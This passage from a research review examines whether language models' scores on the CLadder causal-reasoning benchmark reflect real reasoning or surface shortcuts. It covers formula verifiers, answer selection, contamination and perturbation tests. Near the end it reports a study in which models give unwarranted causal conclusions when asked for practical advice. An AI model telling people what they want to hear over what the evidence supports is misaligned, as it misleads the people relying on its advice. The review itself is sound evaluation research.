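Rule 2 turns do(X=1) into X=1 in the first factor, because holding preparation fixed blocks the only backdoor path. Rule 3 removes do(X=1) from the second:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = Σ P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=z) × P(Z=z)

DoVerifier handles equivalences like the one rule 2 establishes here, between P(Y | do(X), Z) and P(Y | X, Z). It starts with the model's formula and applies every rule that the graph permits, then does the same with each new formula. If it reaches the reference formula within 20 steps, it accepts the model's version. The search, as He and colleagues define it, covers single conditional probabilities but not sums, so the complete adjustment formula above is outside its scope.

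He and colleagues tested four small open-weight models on CLadder, using a prompt with two worked examples. They compared DoVerifier with exact matching and with GPT-4o as a judge. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the models could revise their formulas.

| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier | DoVerifier, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
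| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Exact matching rejected more than a third of Mistral's formulas that DoVerifier accepted. GPT-4o was also too strict. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 88% of formulas matched the reference exactly, but GPT-4o accepted only 66%, so it must have rejected many that were identical to the reference.

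These figures are not comparable with accuracy on yes/no questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote an acceptable formula 90% of the time, but in Clarke and colleagues' test it answered only 55.7% of questions correctly. The prompts differed, and a model can also write a correct formula but put the wrong numbers into it.

The formula scores may also overstate how much causal inference the models did. Most of the equivalences that DoVerifier found turned an expression with do( ) into one without it. A model can therefore get full credit for merely restating the question in do-notation, while DoVerifier does the derivation, which is CausalCoT's fifth step and the hardest one for models.

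Another weakness is that DoVerifier can base its check on the graph that the prompt asks each model to draw. If a model leaves out a confounder, P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) become equivalent in its graph, although they differ in the real problem.

In the feedback experiment, DoVerifier checked a formula for problems without access to the reference. It might flag, for example, that the formula conditions on a mediator and so blocks part of the effect. The model then got one chance to revise. Scores rose for all four models, most for Llama 3.1 8B. He and colleagues caution that asking again may itself explain part of the gain, and they did not test a second attempt without specific feedback.

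### Choosing among several answers

Symbolic checks can also select an answer when a model produces several, instead of the usual method of taking the most common one. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) shows how the usual method goes wrong when a question has more than one correct answer. If a model answers correctly 60% of the time, divided equally among four correct answers, and gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, each correct answer gets 15% of the votes and the wrong one wins. Taking more samples makes that result more certain.

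Their program, CALVER, scores each attempt on six checks, including whether the proposed method is valid for the causal graph and whether the final answer follows from the computed result. It then selects the attempt with the highest score, or the earliest one if there is a tie.

Vaidya and colleagues ran their main test on CLEAR, a different benchmark with questions such as "find one valid adjustment set". CALVER chose a correct answer 42.1% of the time, compared with 30.9% for voting and 27.4% for a language model acting as judge. At least one of the eight attempts was correct in only 51.8% of cases, so no selection method could have scored higher than that. CALVER had an advantage because it checked answers with the same rule that was used to score them.

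They also used DoVerifier to choose among formulas on 240 questions about identifying causal effects. Selecting the first formula it could prove, without access to the reference, raised accuracy from 49.6% to 80.0%.

The benefit would probably be smaller on CLadder's own yes/no questions, because each has only one correct answer and correct votes cannot split. The most similar questions in the paper are about whether an average treatment effect exceeds a given threshold. CALVER scored 79.9% on them, and voting scored 77.0%.

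## Do high scores show causal reasoning? (the dispute of 2025 and 2026)

According to Clarke and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, CLadder's paper was cited more than 380 times in less than three years, and more than 20 other evaluations of language models used its data. Researchers have often cited the results as evidence that models can reason about causes. Clarke and colleagues disputed this in 2026. They think recent models most likely saw CLadder questions during training and learned surface patterns that predict the answers. Their experiments show that a program can score well on CLadder without causal reasoning, but the evidence that recent models got their scores that way is much weaker.

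### Patterns in the questions

Clarke and colleagues searched the generator's code and output for shortcuts, surface patterns that predict the right answer. Collider-bias questions have the simplest shortcut. The generator calculates a correlation and prints it in the question, but sets the answer from the wording alone. For example, the answer is no if the question asks whether talent affects effort, and yes if it asks whether talent does not affect effort.

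A model can answer most questions about the average treatment effect (ATE) by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even when the question lists seven probabilities. In the dismissal item described earlier, the first two figures are 16% and 52%, the chances of dismissal without and with the manager's signature when the chief executive does not want the employee fired. The signature also raises the chance when the executive does, so a model can ignore the remaining numbers. The comparison would be unreliable in the course example, where the course helps prepared students and harms unprepared ones, but the generator evidently produces few such cases. Questions about the effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) have a very similar pattern.

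Someone can also often answer a question without reading the numbers if they know its story and whether it comes from the easy or hard set. In the easy set, the causes in each of the 37 stories with real words work in a consistent direction, and the hard set reverses those directions.

Some of these shortcuts match sound reasoning. When nothing confounds the treatment, comparing two probabilities is the correct way to find its effect, and the graph in a collider-bias question does imply that neither cause affects the other. But a correct answer does not show whether the model checked the graph before using the shortcut.

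### What simple models can learn

Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on features that don't use the causal graph. These include the question's length, its first, second and last probabilities, their products, which of them is larger, and whether words such as "increase" appear. The forest answered 86.8% of held-out questions correctly, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning. OpenAI's models with reasoning still scored higher than the forest. Clarke and colleagues recommend comparing language models with a simple trained model instead of with guessing.

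The forest's score may be somewhat inflated. CLadder often has questions about the same quantity in opposite wordings, so a random split would put some questions in the training set and their opposite-worded versions in the test set.

An earlier study had found little evidence of shortcuts in CLadder. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) examined 19 benchmarks, including 8,917 CLadder questions. They trained logistic regression classifiers to predict the answers, mostly from the words and pairs of adjacent words in each question. They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, and treated values above 0.2 as a detectable pattern. For a benchmark with equal numbers of yes and no answers, that means more than 60% accuracy. Nine of the 19 benchmarks exceeded 0.2. Clarke and colleagues report that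 CLadder was among the least open to shortcuts.

The two results are compatible. Logistic regression gives each word its own weight and adds the weights up. In an ATE question, neither the word "increase" nor the order of the two probabilities predicts the answer by itself, because the answer depends on both together. A forest can learn such combinations, especially when one of its features indicates which probability is larger.

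Language models can learn to answer the questions from examples too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters that had probably not seen CLadder. Before fine-tuning, the models scored 52% to 64% on the newly generated questions. After training on 2,000 public examples, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000, above 94%. The smallest model improved about as fast as the largest, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign that the models were learning superficial features.

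That is plausible, since the training rewarded only the final yes or no and gave the models no practice writing out a calculation. But a model that had learned a correct method would also do well on new questions from the same generator. The experiment also differs from ordinary exposure to the dataset, because the fine-tuned models went through the examples five times with the answers attached, while a commercial model may have been trained on a few copies among vast amounts of other text.

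### Did recent models learn the same shortcuts?

Outside researchers cannot check whether OpenAI trained its models on CLadder questions. Exposure is plausible because many public repositories hold copies. As a more direct sign, Clarke and colleagues report that the developers of CausalARC, another causal benchmark, saw OpenAI's o4-mini produce CLadder-style output without any prompting.

They also show that scores have risen with models' release dates, but newer models are better at arithmetic and logic in general. The trend has exceptions. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 66.7%, below the 71.0% of GPT-4, which is three years older.

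Exposure would explain the high scores only if the models had also learned the shortcuts. One way to test this is to compare the random forest with the reasoning models on each query type. The percentages below come from Clarke and colleagues, who do not make this comparison or draw the conclusions that follow it. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with reasoning.

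| Query type | Random forest | Three reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.8 | 91.7 to 94.7 |
| Marginal distribution | 93.8 | 98.8 to 99.1 |
| Correlation | 90.4 | 93.2 to 94.2 |
| Explaining away | 92.2 | 98.3 to 98.4 |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 99.1 to 99.6 |
| Backdoor adjustment set | 62.2 | 92.4 to 93.2 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 58.6 to 94.5 |
| Effect on the treated (ETT) | 99.0 | 88.3 to 88.6 |
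| Natural direct effect | 81.2 | 86.8 to 91.1 |
| Natural indirect effect | 81.5 | 89.6 to 93.5 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 88.9 to 94.0 |

On deterministic counterfactuals, the forest did no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.0%. The forest's features may have missed a subtler pattern. The fine-tuned models must have learned either such a pattern or the logic, because a model that guessed on these questions would need to score nearly 99% on the others to reach 94% overall.

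Collider-bias questions have the easiest shortcut, and the forest answered all of them correctly. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 58.6% on them and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7%. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should have learned this shortcut, although it may have seen few examples, since such questions are rare in the main public file.

The ETT scores are the most informative. Comparing the first two probabilities reproduces almost all the official answers, but the reasoning models' answers differed from more than 11% of them, so the models were not just comparing those probabilities. If some of the official answers are wrong, as suggested earlier, a forest trained on them would learn the errors.

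Reasoning also raises a model's score by 9 to 15 points with no change in its training data. Exposure alone cannot explain that gain, although longer reasoning could help a model apply a pattern more reliably.

The shortcut explanation better fits models that answer without reasoning, but even they may not need exposure to CLadder to find the shortcut, since comparing two numbers is an obvious thing to try. GPT-4's June 2023 version predates the dataset's upload to Hugging Face and scored 98.5% on average treatment effect (ATE) questions. OLMo-3.1-32B, one of the four models that had probably not seen CLadder, scored 97.3% on ATE questions before fine-tuning.

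### Questions with parts removed

Clarke and colleagues then removed information that causal inference requires: the opening statement about a self-contained world, the description of the causal graph, or both. The scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models were unlikely to be doing formal causal reasoning.

However, the rest of the question often makes up for the missing graph. Marginal and correlation questions, nearly a quarter of the test set, need only ordinary probability. In the others, the variable names suggest the graph's arrows. For example, a reader can guess that setting an alarm makes it ring. Which probabilities the question lists is also a hint. If it lists the chance of ringing for each combination of the husband's and wife's actions, both actions probably affect the alarm.

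Clarke and colleagues generated their questions without CLadder's surface alterations, so the set seems to have had no nonsense-word version. Removing the graph from questions about nonsense words such as "zory" and "gwet" would be a better test, because the names would not help a model guess the missing graph.

In a harsher test, Clarke and colleagues removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, although they had expected accuracy to fall to 50%.

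That expectation is too strict when only one number is missing. Suppose a question says that the alarm rings 10% of the time if the husband does not set it, and omits the figure for when he does. The missing figure is more likely to be above 10% than below. If both figures are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, guessing this way gives the right answer 75% of the time across such questions.

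Models also score above chance when all the probabilities are removed, which is harder to explain. Three query types (deterministic counterfactuals, backdoor questions and collider bias) need no probabilities, but they make up about 15% of the set, so perfect answers on them would add only about 7 points. The models probably also guessed from everyday knowledge of the stories or from patterns in the wording. This shows that they can guess well when they cannot calculate, but they may still calculate when they have the numbers.

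Clarke and colleagues also deleted one token at a time from marginal questions and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut accuracy from 100% to about 0%. On a nearly identical question with different variables, the model was right only 8% of the time even with nothing deleted. One would expect a model that works out the answer to be more stable. But these results seem to come from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which got 74.9% of marginal questions right, compared with 99.1% with reasoning. It is still unknown whether the model is as fragile with reasoning.

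### A different benchmark

A general skill should carry over to similar questions in other benchmarks, so Clarke and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on CounterBench, Chen and colleagues' 2025 set of counterfactual questions with invented names. The models all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. Reasoning hardly helped; GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.3% without it and 52.1% with it.

The prompt accounts for some of this. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, and GPT-4o scored 52.2%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the same model did about as badly with a standard prompt but reached 89.4% with CoIn. A score near 50% therefore does not show that a model cannot answer the questions.

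This does not explain the reasoning models' scores, because those models can work through a question before giving a one-word answer. GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.4% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals right, so it can probably follow a chain of events that GPT-4o can follow when given instructions.

One possible cause is that CounterBench relies on conventions that its questions do not state. The two doctoral students who served as Chen and colleagues' human baseline received practice examples and detailed guidelines beforehand and discussed how to answer. CoIn introduces conventions through worked examples, one of which includes an observation that the example's own rules make impossible. Another possible cause is a scoring error. Reading the models' reasoning would help to identify the cause.

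The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues write that it "transfers", which implies that they trained it on CLadder, but they do not say so explicitly. Transfer would be surprising because CounterBench most resembles CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, on which the forest scored 48.6%, and lacks the probabilities behind many of the forest's features. If they instead retrained the forest on CounterBench, its score shows that CounterBench has its own shortcuts.

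The fine-tuned models provide clearer evidence. After training on 4,000 CLadder questions, their scores on CounterBench rose from about 50% to between 59.2% and 71.5%, so what they learned, whether shortcuts or logic, partly carried over. If OpenAI's models had learned the same things through exposure, they should also have scored above chance. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the leading models do not seem to rely on the features that the forest and the fine-tuned models use, which weakens their case that exposure explains the high scores.

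### Renamed variables and changed numbers

If a model only compares two numbers, renaming the variables should not change its accuracy. Yu and Zhou tested this by replacing names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X1 and X2 while keeping the numbers and the correct answer the same. On rung 2 (intervention) questions from the commonsense set, average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 54.2% for five small models and from 64.2% to 57.5% for nine large ones.

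For the small models, the drop was largest on ATE questions, at 10.7 points. The change also varied by story, from a drop of 21.3 points in stories about vaccines to a gain of 8.8 points in stories about water. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models relied on familiar associations between the names.

Renaming made almost no difference to accuracy on nonsense-word questions, and Yu and Zhou treat this result as confirmation. But the small models were already near chance on those questions, so they had little accuracy to lose. They were also near chance on rung 1 (association), where they averaged 50.8% before the renaming and 51.2% after it.

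The renaming also damaged some questions. Yu and Zhou print three examples, and two of them no longer ask the same thing:

- The original asks whether taking all assigned drugs increases the chance of freckles. In the renamed version, freckles become X3, but the question asks about X2, which stands for "treatment".
- The original asks whether drinking coffee makes an alarm more likely to ring. The renamed version still gives figures for people who "drink coffee", but asks about the effect of "X2 coffee".

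Yu and Zhou chose examples with especially large drops in confidence, so these examples may be worse than most. They call the problem mildly ungrammatical phrasing and argue that it cannot explain the overall pattern. Still, faulty substitutions could account for part of the gap. They would be rarer in nonsense-word questions, where each name is a single invented word.

The models in the main test also had to answer immediately. When Yu and Zhou tried the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the gap shrank to 3.2 points, though about 20% of its outputs were unreadable. GPT-5.5 with reasoning did equally well on CLadder's commonsense and nonsense questions, so the results for immediate answers are weak evidence about newer reasoning models.

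*Vernier* (Yu, 2026), a follow-up by Caliper's first author, trained models on pairs of original and renamed questions. In several Qwen and Llama models, a small update closed the gap, mainly by improving answers to the renamed versions. Yu concludes that these models still had the needed information after the renaming but did not use it in the same way. The update did not work reliably in every model family.

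In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) took 8,305 CLadder questions, excluding the backdoor and collider-bias types, and added a sentence to each telling the model to suppose that one of the probabilities was different. They converted each question into a short program to compute the new answer. Accuracy fell by about 20% for the best model in each of three families: Microsoft's Phi, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT. Adding irrelevant information reduced accuracy less.

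A model that had memorised answers would do badly on this test, but so would one that struggles to revise a number and recalculate. The prompt allowed only a yes or no answer, so models without built-in reasoning could not write out the calculation. Some of the added sentences were also hard to read. In one, the model has to suppose a new probability of the alarm ringing "given that alarm did not set by husband alarm set by wife".

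### What CLadder leaves out

A model that answered every CLadder question by sound reasoning would still have shown only part of what causal judgement requires. CLadder supplies the causal graph and the data, and the answer must be yes or no even when the effect is not strictly determined, as in the college-proximity question. In practice, someone first has to decide whether the evidence supports a causal conclusion at all.

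Okumura (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. Four models (two of Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) received six business scenarios about adopting generative AI, each describing a correlation that did not justify a causal claim. The models withheld a causal conclusion in 91.7% to 100% of their responses when the prompt asked for an academic assessment, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it asked for practical advice on the same evidence.

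The models could still identify the problem. When briefly asked to reconsider the judgement in terms of causal relationships, they expressed the missing caution in 71.4% to 100% of responses.
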